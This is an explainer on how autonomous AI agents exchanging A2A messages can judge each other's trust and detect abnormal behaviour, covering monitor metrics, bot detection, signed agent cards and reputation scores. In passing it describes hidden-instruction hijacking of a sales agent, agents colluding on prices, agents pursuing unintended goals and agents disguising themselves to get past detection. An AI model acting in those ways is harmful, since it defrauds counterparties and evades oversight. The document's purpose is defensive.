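# Trust between autonomous AI agents: detecting when one agent in an exchange begins to behave abnormally

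## What do trust and abnormal behaviour mean between AI agents?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, such as calling a software tool or sending a message to another agent. Several agents that exchange messages to do a task form a multi-agent system. One company may run all of them, or each may have its own operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. When two agents in an exchange have different operators, each is the other's counterparty, and neither can inspect the other's internal workings. Trust then becomes a practical problem, because a counterparty that behaved well for months may stop doing so, and someone has to detect the change.

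Software agents predate language models, and in the 1990s they exchanged messages in formal languages with hand-built vocabularies. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes these languages as rich in meaning but too brittle for open-ended use. Agents built on language models can work from ordinary text, so they can deal with partners they weren't designed for. This flexibility also means that nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do.

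Much of the traffic uses two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, summarises A2A as four objects. An agent card is a file, usually at a fixed web address, that lists an agent's identity, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed". Agents exchange messages, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. A client can see the other agent's card and the progress of the task, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

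Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the two protocols with a restaurant's agent that orders ingredients from supplier agents. Suppose a retailer buys coffee in a similar way. Every morning its purchasing agent reads the stock records through MCP, finds that it needs, say, 400 cases, and opens an A2A task with the supplier's sales agent. The sales agent checks its own price list, which the retailer never sees, and returns a quote. The retailer has told its agent to accept any quote up to £50 a case and to pay on delivery. For months the quotes have stayed between £38 and £42, and nobody at either firm reads the messages. Then one Tuesday the sales agent quotes £46 and asks for payment in advance.

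### Trust, and three things close to it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an influential definition from management research. It defines trust as a readiness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because one expects that party to do some particular thing that matters, even if one can't monitor or control it. For software, trust can be defined more simply as one agent's expectation, under risk, that another will do a given thing. The purchasing agent trusts the sales agent to quote the agreed prices and to see that the coffee arrives, but need not trust it with anything else.

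Trust between agents involves risk by definition. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats dependence on another autonomous agent as a gamble, since the dependent agent cannot compel the outcome it is waiting for. Checking the other agent less often saves work but increases the risk. More is at stake in a chain of agents because, as *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out, one agent's error can become another's input without any person inspecting it.

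Whether a language-model agent "expects" anything is debatable. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. This matters less for the retailer than it seems, because its expectation can be a setting that a person chose, such as the £50 limit or the number of quotes that the firm checks against the market.

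Trust also differs from predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict the punishment, but nobody trusts the boss enough to risk bringing the news. A monitor that compares an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour measures predictability. It can show that the sales agent is behaving as it always has, but not whether that behaviour is acceptable.

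Identity, authority and competence are also easy to confuse with trust. Identity is who the agent is. A signed agent card lets a client check that nobody has altered the card, but the signature doesn't cover the agent's conduct. Authority is what an agent may do. The purchasing agent has authority to spend up to £50 a case, whether or not it spends the money sensibly. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats authority as part of trust, which it divides into strength (how far one agent accepts another's claims), scope (what it authorises the other to do) and revocability (how fast it can withdraw permission). Keeping scope separate seems cleaner, because authority can grow without trust growing. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that delegation itself can widen authority unless explicit rules prevent it, as could happen if the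 sales agent hands part of an order to a delivery agent with access to more systems.

Competence is whether the agent is able to do the thing. The card lists skills, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for A2A, describes as behaviours that the agent is likely to succeed at. That description comes from the agent's own side. And an able agent may still not deliver. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore separate the belief that a partner can do something from the belief that it will, and they split the second belief again into intention and persistence. Their formula for the degree of trust is a product:

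degree of trust = opportunity × ability × (intention × persistence)

Each term is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the trusting party believes that part. "Opportunity" covers circumstances outside the partner, such as whether the supplier's warehouse is open.

Castelfranchi and Falcone keep the beliefs that make up trust separate because the same degree of trust can call for different responses. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust in commerce adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Suppose the retailer is sure of the sales agent's ability. If a flood has cut opportunity to 0.6 while intention and persistence together stand at 0.9, the degree of trust is 0.54, and the retailer needs another source of coffee for a week. If opportunity is 0.9 and intention and persistence together have fallen to 0.6, the degree of trust is again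 0.54, but the retailer should look hard at the sales agent before paying for anything. The formula assumes that the beliefs are independent, which is doubtful (a hijacking could damage ability and intention together), but the argument for keeping them separate doesn't depend on multiplying them.

### Five causes, one symptom

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from a baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which an observer compares anything new. *Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods from many fields, defines anomalies as patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour. This definition applies whatever the cause and whether or not there is harm. The £46 quote is an anomaly because it lies outside the range of the past few months. If the price had risen by 20p a week until it reached £46, this would be drift, a gradual departure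 from earlier behaviour, and no single morning's quote would have looked odd.

The most mundane possible explanation for the sales agent's behaviour is a fault. Its pricing tool may have returned the price of a larger case, or the agent may have misread the request. Yuan and colleagues note that A2A and MCP ensure that a message is well formed but do not determine whether two agents interpret it in the same way. Faulty tools can also mislead an otherwise sound agent. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a study of anomaly detection in agents, gives the example of a clinic's triage tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry. The agent's next step is then wrong, even though nobody intended harm.

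An update could also cause this. The supplier may have replaced the underlying language model overnight, and the new model may apply the instructions about regular customers' discounts more narrowly. The supplier might be content with the result. The supplier fills in a version field on the agent card, but A2A doesn't let the retailer see the model behind the agent.

Or an outsider may have altered the agent's behaviour, which makes it a compromised agent. The attacker can do this without stealing a password. An instruction hidden in a document the sales agent reads could be enough to make it ask for advance payment, perhaps into the attacker's account. The agent would still have its genuine card and full authority to sell coffee.

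A fourth cause is that the agent pursues a goal its operator did not intend, which can happen without a defect or an attacker. If the supplier told the agent to raise the margin on each order, the agent may have settled on charging the most to customers who never question a price. The supplier also wanted to keep the retailer as a customer, but did not include that in the instructions.

Lastly, agents can collude, which means they coordinate at the expense of someone outside the arrangement. For example, the sales agents of two rival suppliers might both settle on a price of £46. The purchasing agent would see only that each supplier had raised its price.

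These causes can overlap, since an update can introduce a fault or an unintended goal. In every case, the retailer sees the same quote of £46 and the same request to pay early. The quote could also be anomalous but legitimate, if a poor harvest had raised the price of coffee in the week that the supplier's finance department tightened its payment terms.

Harmful behaviour can also be statistically normal. If the sales agent has overcharged by £2 a case since its first day, the baseline includes the overcharge, and a monitor would be more likely to raise an alarm if the agent suddenly began charging the correct price. The retailer can learn from an alarm that something has changed, but to learn why, it needs other evidence, such as a rival's quote or a telephone call to the supplier. The cause matters because the retailer should correct a wrong case size but stop the payment if there was a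 hidden instruction.

### Three kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues distinguish three kinds of anomaly. The simplest is the point anomaly, a single item that is unusual compared with everything else on record. A quote of £4,600 a case would be a point anomaly, and a fixed price limit would catch it.

A contextual anomaly is behaviour that is abnormal only in its context. Suppose the supplier clears old stock every January at 30 per cent off. The same discount in June ought to raise a question, even though the supplier has offered it many times before. A monitor needs the date, or whatever other context is relevant, to detect the anomaly.

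A collective anomaly is a sequence that is abnormal even though each item in it looks normal on its own. For example, a sales agent asks a purchasing agent to confirm the delivery address on Monday, asks which invoices need a person's approval on Tuesday, and asks what the approval limit is on Wednesday. On Thursday it sends an invoice for £20 less than that limit. Any one of these messages could come from a diligent supplier, but together they look like preparation for fraud. A monitor that judges messages one at a time cannot detect this pattern.

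Liu and colleagues work with a related division, fitted to an agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results. They look only at the tool calls and what goes in and out of them. In their scheme a trace is normal if it passes two checks:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

P is the path of tool calls. Struc(P) holds if the order of the calls fits patterns from earlier normal runs, Sem(P) holds if the content makes sense from step to step, and ∧ means "and". The clinic agent fails the structural check if it picks a medical department before looking up the symptoms. It fails the semantic check if it follows a familiar order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The supplier could apply both checks to its sales agent, but the retailer could not, because A2A does not expose the sales agent's tool calls.

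### How to score a monitor

Suppose the retailer uses a monitor to watch 1,000 exchanges with sales agents, and people later find that 50 of those exchanges were abnormal. The counts below are invented, but a real test produces a table with the same layout.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal exchanges | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Normal exchanges | 19 | 931 | 950 |
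| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of abnormal cases that the monitor flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags, which is 19 of 950, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which is 40 of 59, or about 68 per cent. Roughly one alarm in three is therefore false, even though the monitor wrongly flags only 2 per cent of normal cases. Precision falls as the base rate, the share of all cases that are abnormal, falls.

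Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is a poor guide here. The monitor in the table scores 97.1 per cent, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 95 per cent.

Researchers often combine precision and recall in a single figure called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table, this gives an F1 of 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a monitor gets a low F1 if it flags everything (perfect recall but very low precision) or flags only the one case it is sure of. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.96 for their method in a corporate procurement scenario with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours, which means precision and recall were both above 0.9. That is a strong result, but the team built the test itself, and nearly one in five of the behaviours was abnormal, far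 more than a retailer would hope to see.

All these figures describe a monitor that answers yes or no. Many monitors produce a score instead, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more abnormal cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three abnormal exchanges score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two normal ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The abnormal exchange scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal exchange, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A monitor that scored at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1. No threshold fully separates the two groups here, because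 the retailer can't catch the abnormal exchange that scored 0.4 without also getting a false alarm from the normal one that scored 0.5.

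## Why is it no longer enough to ask whether a visitor is a human or a bot?

Long before AI agents began to trade, websites sorted their visitors into people and bots, which are programs that visit sites automatically. Site owners assumed that legitimate visitors were people and that automation was suspect, except for a few well-known programs such as Google's indexing crawler. They also assumed that one check at the start of a visit was enough. This was often a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or tick box that should be easy for a person but hard for a program.

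Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains that "human detection" online has meant detecting the patterns people produce when they use a keyboard, a screen and a browser. Cloudflare, an infrastructure company that serves more than a fifth of all websites, sells this kind of detection. Site owners used the patterns as an indirect sign of whether a visitor would cause trouble, which worked reasonably well while few people sent programs to do their shopping.

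### Customers who send a program

Suppose the retailer also has an online shop, and a customer asks an AI assistant to order two bags of coffee. If the shop blocks the assistant because it is automated, the retailer loses the sale. The same check lets in a person with a stolen card. Cloudflare calls such visitors "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans".

It isn't clear how many customers shop this way. *As Consumers Turn To Agentic AI Use Cases, Businesses Must Adapt*, from the research firm Forrester, reports that 53 per cent of US Generation Z consumers are interested in delegating travel, concerts and other experiences to agents, but this doesn't show how many do so. Server logs are firmer but narrower evidence. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) counted about 11,100 visits a day to its own site from the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT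 user asks for something, against 790 from the program that gathers training data for OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's visits to that site were therefore made for a person waiting for the result. However, the figures come from one publisher with an unusual readership, and fetching an article is much simpler than buying coffee.

Companies that screen phone and video calls used to detect an artificial voice and automatically decline whatever it asked for, such as a transfer of funds, according to Semafor's *The rise of AI agents is jamming up security firms* (2026). Now that agents pay tuition fees and gather health information for real customers, these companies have to work out which agents are malicious. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company Pindrop, told Semafor that whether to give an agent access is "not a binary decision". Pindrop was building tools for this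 but would not describe them.

Automation has also become harder to recognise. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested six web agents against common defences and found that some got past all of them. The researchers could still tell all six from people by combining technical traces of the network connection and the browser.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) also studied behaviour in *FP-Agent*. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum, then recorded 1,000 visits from each of seven browsing agents and 546 in total from 56 students. Some agents pasted their text all at once, and others typed with a hundredth of a second or less between keys. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they were about to click. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement reached an F1 above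 0.99.

When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it was not trained on, its F1 fell to 0.63–0.80. The classifier had to identify the specific agent as well as separate agents from people, so part of that fall may come from mistaking one agent for another. Adding browser details brought the score back above 0.93. The team also switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, which fully blocked one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus was on Cloudflare's own register of bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself.

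### Visits that change halfway through

A check at the start of a visit also misses whatever happens afterwards. In July 2026 Cloudflare launched Precursor, a tool that runs code in the visitor's browser and monitors the visitor's behavior until the visit ends. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* explains that modern automation can look legitimate in short bursts.

Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that, in the weeks after the launch, Cloudflare often saw suspicious behaviour begin in the middle of a session. Sessions also often passed from a human to an agent and back. For example, a shopper might browse the site themselves and leave the checkout to an agent. Classifying that session only once, at the start or the end, would mislabel part of it.

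Lee and Elmore's figures cover 24 hours, in which Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (a zone is roughly one website's domain), or about 2,800 per zone. An evaluation isn't a visitor, though, and they don't give the share of sessions that changed hands or turned suspicious. They also don't check Precursor's classifications against sessions whose true history was known, so some of the apparent handovers could be Precursor classifying the same person inconsistently. The post is reasonable evidence that such sessions exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

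Others describe the same problem without measuring it. Semafor mentions agents that begin with good intentions and turn against their users once the users relax control. Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* warns buyers of security software that an identified, approved agent can start behaving maliciously. The supplier's sales agent would fit this description if somebody had hijacked it on Monday night.

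Forrester's *Bot Management Graduates* renamed the "bot management software" market "bot and agent trust management software". Tytunovich (2025), in *From Blocking Bots to Building Trust*, written for the vendor CHEQ, dates the change to 3 October 2025. Under Forrester's definition, the software analyses the intent of automated traffic, maintains "ongoing trust relationships" with good bots and agents, and rejects or misdirects malicious ones. It also has to connect an agent to the customer it is acting for. Forrester's new question is "How much do I trust this bot, AI agent, or human?", and the site should choose its response according to the answer. Maynard's *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, from the security company Akamai, applies this to a shop that lets an agent browse the catalogue freely but scores every attempt to check out.

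Nearly everyone reporting this change has a commercial interest in it, so their figures need care. Cloudflare, Akamai and CHEQ sell the software, and Forrester sells advice about which software to buy. HUMAN Security, another vendor, says agent traffic grew by 6,900 per cent during 2025, while Forrester called such traffic a small fraction of the total when it renamed the market. Both can be true, because traffic that grew seventyfold from a very small base may still be a small share of the total. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports Cloudflare's count that bots make about 57 per cent of web requests, but that count covers every kind of bot, including crawlers unrelated to agents. The two detection tests came from university teams with no product to sell. Their results support the claim that the old checks miss many agents, but they don't measure how many agents there are.

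### When the visitor and the host are both agents

In all these cases, a website is assessing a visitor. No website is involved when the retailer's purchasing agent deals with the supplier's sales agent, and both firms already know that the other side is a program. The sales agent was a program every morning it quoted £40, and it is still one on the day it asks for £46 and advance payment, so asking whether it is a bot can't detect the change.

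Most of the evidence that websites use is also missing when two agents exchange A2A messages. The behavioural signals that Wang and colleagues measured come from typing, scrolling and moving a mouse, which neither agent does. Precursor depends on the visitor's browser running the website's code, and the supplier has no reason to let its sales agent run the retailer's code. A few technical traces remain. One that Fayolle and colleagues used is the list of encryption settings a program offers when it opens a secure connection, which often identifies the software. The supplier could record this list for the purchasing agent and notice if it changed. But an agent that had picked up a hidden instruction would probably still connect through the same software, so the list would stay the same.

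A test that keeps programs out wouldn't help either, because honest partners are programs too, and the sales agent has no person on hand to pass the test for it. Someone at the retailer could phone the supplier, as a careful buyer might before paying in advance, but doing that for thousands of small exchanges a day would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

High speed is also normal between agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the detection company Resemble AI, suggests looking for accounts that read 400 emails in two minutes at three in the morning, a check that would flag agents working normally. That speed also leaves a monitor very little time. The classifier that Wang and colleagues built kept improving for roughly three minutes when it had only behavioural data, and for about one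 minute when it also had browser details, but the purchasing agent could receive a quote and accept it in a few seconds.

It is also less clear which side is at risk. On the web, the site does most of the checking because scrapers and fraudsters want to exploit it. In the coffee example, the purchasing agent is the visitor, yet it is asked to pay first. The supplier might also ship 400 cases to a purchasing agent whose operator never pays. Each side needs to monitor the other, but can only compare the messages, their timing and what happens afterwards (such as whether the coffee arrives) with earlier dealings.

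### Why the old question survives

Several large American banks still want to tell humans from machines. In October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in with a customer's password. An agent that does so looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems and has the same permissions. Wells Fargo did not block agents outright, but its new terms treat any transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

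The banks' caution doesn't prove that agents were stealing money. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports behind the story don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses, and National Law Review puts Schwab's blocks at only 10 to 20 a week. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's savings from an account paying about 0.1 per cent to one paying 3.3 per cent or more, and one estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Even so, a bank can't apply any policy on agents until it knows it is dealing with one.

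Ahmed divides agents into those that declare themselves, those that don't, and those that alter their technical traces to pass for a person. He says that a check for "human or not" often misses the second group and almost always misses the third. He sells a remedy, but the independent tests also found agents getting past existing defences. *From Agents to Assistants*, by Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, describes scrapers that instead label themselves as ChatGPT's page-fetcher, because sites hesitate to turn ChatGPT away. Signing schemes such as Web Bot Auth make a false label harder to use, but an agent posing as a person can choose not to sign.

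Fake accounts are a second reason to keep asking whether a visitor is a human or a bot. The same Cloudflare essay that calls this division misleading says that the ability to detect automation "remains critical", and lists fake account creation and advertising fraud among the abuses that sites try to prevent. Advertisers pay for people to see their advertisements, so they still need to know whether a visitor is human. Accounts that are easy to open also make past conduct a less reliable basis for trust. A blocked visitor can return under a new name without its bad record, and one operator with a thousand accounts could pose as a thousand satisfied customers of the supplier's sales agent.

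The third reason is accountability. A contract like Wells Fargo's sets in advance who bears a loss, so no one has to find out whether the customer or the agent made the payment. That may meet the bank's legal needs, but it doesn't help the customer stop the next payment.

In practice, the banks are asking both questions. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab is blocking agents that log in as customers while building an approved connection through MCP that would let outside agents read balances but not move money. This is the kind of graded answer Forrester describes, and it works only if agents can't bypass it by posing as the customer.

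Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account. That rule works only if the bank can tell, when it receives an approval, that a person gave it. The retailer would face the same problem if it required an employee to approve every advance payment. If the purchasing agent can log in to the approval system with that employee's password, it can approve the payment itself.

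## What can identity checks and reputation tell one agent about another?

A digital signature is better evidence of who sent a message than a password is. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from a holder of the private key, and the private key never has to leave the signer's computer.

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), applies this to programs that visit websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. The standard's main aim is continuity, meaning that a site can tell it is dealing with the same party as before.

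### What a signature proves

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to read the supplier's online catalogue. The retailer first creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed address on its own website. Each visit then works like this:

1. The agent's software assembles a short text. It contains the supplier's domain name, the address of the retailer's key file, the times at which the signature begins and expires, a fingerprint that identifies the key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
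2. The software signs the text with the private key. It sends the request with three extra headers (lines of information that accompany a web request), which hold the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the key file.
3. The supplier's server fetches the key file over an encrypted connection, or uses a recent copy, and picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
4. The server rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the server can't obtain the key, "unverified".

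A verified result proves that someone holding a key from that file signed that text. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A missing signature proves nothing, since most web requests don't have one.

The signature may also cover less than the supplier expects. The minimum version covers the supplier's domain but not the page requested or the content sent. Anyone who copies such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest of the content, a short code that changes if the content changes. Both are optional. The draft does not require a digest, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages, whereas an order for 400 cases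 of coffee depends on the content sent.

If a thief copies the private key, the retailer can only delete the matching public key from its file. Other sites will accept the thief's signatures until their saved copies of the file expire, which would take up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, limits the scheme to websites that mainly serve people and excludes agent-to-agent interfaces and the tracking of bots' reputations. Two firms could still use the same kind of signature for A2A messages, which travel over the same web protocol. But the £46 quote would pass the check, because the supplier's software would sign it with the genuine key even if a hidden instruction had changed what the sales agent wrote. The signature does protect the retailer from a stranger posing as the supplier, and it gives the retailer a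 stable name under which to record the supplier's behaviour.

### Claims on the agent card

An agent card is a self-declaration. Google Cloud's reference describes even the network address on it as the preferred one "as declared by the agent". A supplier can sign its card, and AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for a toolkit for building agents, recommends this because somebody who swaps the card could send the retailer's agent to a different server or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. Signing and checking are both optional, so a supplier may sign a card that no customer ever checks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A, the client checks a card by putting its fields into a standard order and testing the signature with the key that the card names. This doesn't test whether the card's claims are true, so a card that passes could still promise "delivers on time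 in 99 per cent of cases" when the supplier has never measured its delivery times.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a similar card for Web Bot Auth, a file in which a signing agent describes its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to visit.

When some agents overstate their quality, choosing a partner by claimed quality can work out worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a program that assigns tasks to ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven agents reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Over 100 tasks, the average quality of the work was 0.55 when the program picked the agent with the highest claim, 0.68 when it picked at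 random, and 0.95 when it picked by true quality.

The set-up makes this result almost inevitable, because a program that always picks the highest claim will pick an exaggerator whenever the exaggerators claim the most. Prakash tried 36 combinations of the share of exaggerators, the size of the exaggeration and the number of agents. Picking by claims was worse than picking at random in 10 of them, mostly when at least 30 per cent of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. So picking by claims is often better than picking at random, but the retailer can't tell from the cards whether it is in one of the bad cases.

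Prakash also ran a small test with three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on ten reasoning tasks. The weakest version, which was instructed to answer in one or two sentences, claimed the highest quality and therefore got all the work. Its answers averaged 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 when the model was chosen at random. Always using the strongest model also gave 9.30, so accurate information about quality was no better than random choice in this test. A gap of 0.4 over ten tasks is weak evidence, and the judge, Claude Sonnet, also graded its own answers.

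As a remedy, Prakash proposes labeling every claim with its source, which could be the agent itself, its observed performance, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark. The 0.95 comes from a simulation that treats verified figures as exactly right. Prakash acknowledges that the protocol doesn't yet have a system for issuing verified figures.

AgentTrust, a tool from the software company Red Hat, tests the claims on an agent's card by generating requests from them (*Auditing behavioral compliance*, 2026). For a sales agent whose card lists only price quotes, an in-scope request might be for the price of 400 cases, and an out-of-scope request might be to book a meeting. AgentTrust also sends near misses, which use the vocabulary of the job but fall outside it, such as a request for the price another customer paid last month. Red Hat found that violations cluster around near misses.

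A language model then rates each reply for compliance from 0 to 1. If the tester can see the agent's trace, AgentTrust also compares the agent's tool calls with the ones it made during the in-scope requests. AgentTrust halves the reply's score if the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused. It sets the score to zero if the agent used an undeclared tool, or answered from the model's memory when it should have looked something up. A single undeclared tool call in any test also reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero.

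The traces matter because a reply can look fine on its own. In one pattern that Red Hat describes, the agent declines an out-of-scope request, but only after calling tools that its card doesn't mention. The retailer would see only the refusal, since A2A hides the sales agent's tool calls. Red Hat gives no figures for how often AgentTrust is right, and it warns that the judging model may share the tested agent's weaknesses. AgentTrust also tests only one request and reply at a time, so it could miss an agent that misbehaves later in a conversation, and an agent that passes could still be hijacked afterward.

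### Reputation as a running count

The retailer can also look at how the sales agent has behaved in the past. In a survey of reputation systems, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe how parties rate each other after a transaction, and how the system combines each party's ratings into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with that party. The prospect of being rated also gives everyone a reason to behave well.

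Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple formula for the score:

score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of good dealings and s the number of bad ones. An agent with no record scores 1/2, and one good dealing raises this to 2/3. The extra 1 and 2 come from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate of good dealings is, given the record so far. Before the first dealing, the curve is flat because every rate from 0 to 1 is considered equally plausible. The score is the average of these rates, weighted by their plausibility. It equals the probability that the next dealing will be good only if the agent's underlying rate stays the same, and the retailer can't assume it will.

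The retailer has no past dealings with a new supplier to count, so it must rely on other buyers' ratings, some of which may be lies. Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to ratings from buyers who have a poor reputation. EigenTrust applies this idea to a whole network at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing, where peers (the participating computers) often sent each other fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

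Each peer subtracts its bad dealings with every other peer from its good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. The system puts these shares in a table, C, with one row for each peer that gives trust, and repeats this calculation until the values settle:

t(k+1) = (1 − a) × Cᵀ × t(k) + a × p

The list t(k) holds every peer's trust after k rounds. Cᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying by it passes each peer's trust on to the peers it rates well, so ratings from highly trusted peers count for more. The list p divides trust equally among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, whom the designers have good reason to think are honest. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that goes back to the pre-trusted peers in each round.

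The pre-trusted peers limit how much trust a group of fake agents can gain. Suppose the retailer is the only pre-trusted agent and gives all its trust to the supplier. The supplier gives 90 per cent of its trust to the retailer and the other 10 per cent to one of two fake agents, which trust only each other. If a is 0.2, the retailer ends up with 0.47 of the total trust, the supplier with 0.38 and the two fakes with 0.15 between them. If a is 0, the fakes keep receiving trust and return none, until they hold almost all of it.

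In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files, even when malicious peers worked together. It would be harder to use among competing companies, because they would have to agree on which agents to trust from the start. EigenTrust also replaces negative results with zero, so a peer gives the same zero trust to a partner that has cheated it as to a stranger.

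### A good record and a sudden turn

Suppose the sales agent has completed 200 good dealings by Monday, but from Tuesday it takes payment in advance and delivers nothing. The table shows its score under the beta formula, first with all dealings weighted equally and then with older dealings given less weight.

| Bad dealings since the turn | All dealings count equally | Discounted by 0.9 at each step |
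|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.948 | 0.374 |

Without discounting, ten bad dealings in a row leave the score at 201 ÷ 212, or 0.948. If the retailer stopped ordering once the score fell below 0.9, it would stop after the twenty-second bad dealing. Each order of 400 cases at £46 a case costs £18,400, so by then the retailer would have paid about £405,000 for coffee it never received.

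Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor. Each time the system records a dealing, it first multiplies the old totals of good and bad dealings by a fixed number, here 0.9. The latest dealing therefore counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, and the one before that as 0.81. The 200 good dealings then add up to about 10, which gives a starting score of 11 ÷ 12, or 0.917. Five bad dealings reduce the good total to 5.9 and raise the bad total to 4.1, so the score falls to 6.9 ÷ 12, or 0.575. After ten bad dealings, it is 0.374. With the same score limit of 0.9, the retailer would stop after the first bad dealing.

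But discounting also erodes the trust an agent has earned. An agent with 200 good dealings scores 0.917 and one with 20 scores 0.907, so the other 180 add only 0.01. Discounting also penalizes honest mistakes. A single late delivery lowers a good supplier's score to 0.833, and the supplier then needs 16 good dealings in a row to get back above 0.9.

If the retailer lowered its limit to 0.8, one mistake wouldn't push a supplier below it, but an honest supplier could still fall below it by chance. If that supplier gets one order in 20 wrong at random, about a third of its mistakes will be followed by another within eight dealings, and two mistakes that close together push the score below 0.8. Statistical change detection offers more careful ways to separate bad luck from a real change.

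Discounting, however heavy, doesn't protect against the first bad dealing. When the £46 quote arrives on Tuesday, the score still reflects the sales agent's behaviour up to Monday. It falls only when somebody records a dealing as bad. If the retailer has paid in advance, that may be days later, when the coffee is overdue and the purchasing agent has placed several more orders. If the coffee does arrive, perhaps nobody will record the higher price as a bad dealing.

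The formula also leaves out the size of each dealing. A dishonest agent could build its record on small orders and then cheat on a large one. The retailer can reduce this risk by weighting each dealing by its value, or by limiting the size of each order it places with an agent whose record contains only small ones.

### New names and false ratings

An attacker can fake both the identities and the ratings that reputation scores depend on. In a Sybil attack, for example, one operator poses as many customers. The usual defence is to make identities harder to obtain, such as by charging a deposit or checking each operator against a company register, but this also deters honest small firms, which can least afford it. A system can also cap each operator's total influence, however many agents it runs, but it first has to find out which agents each operator runs.

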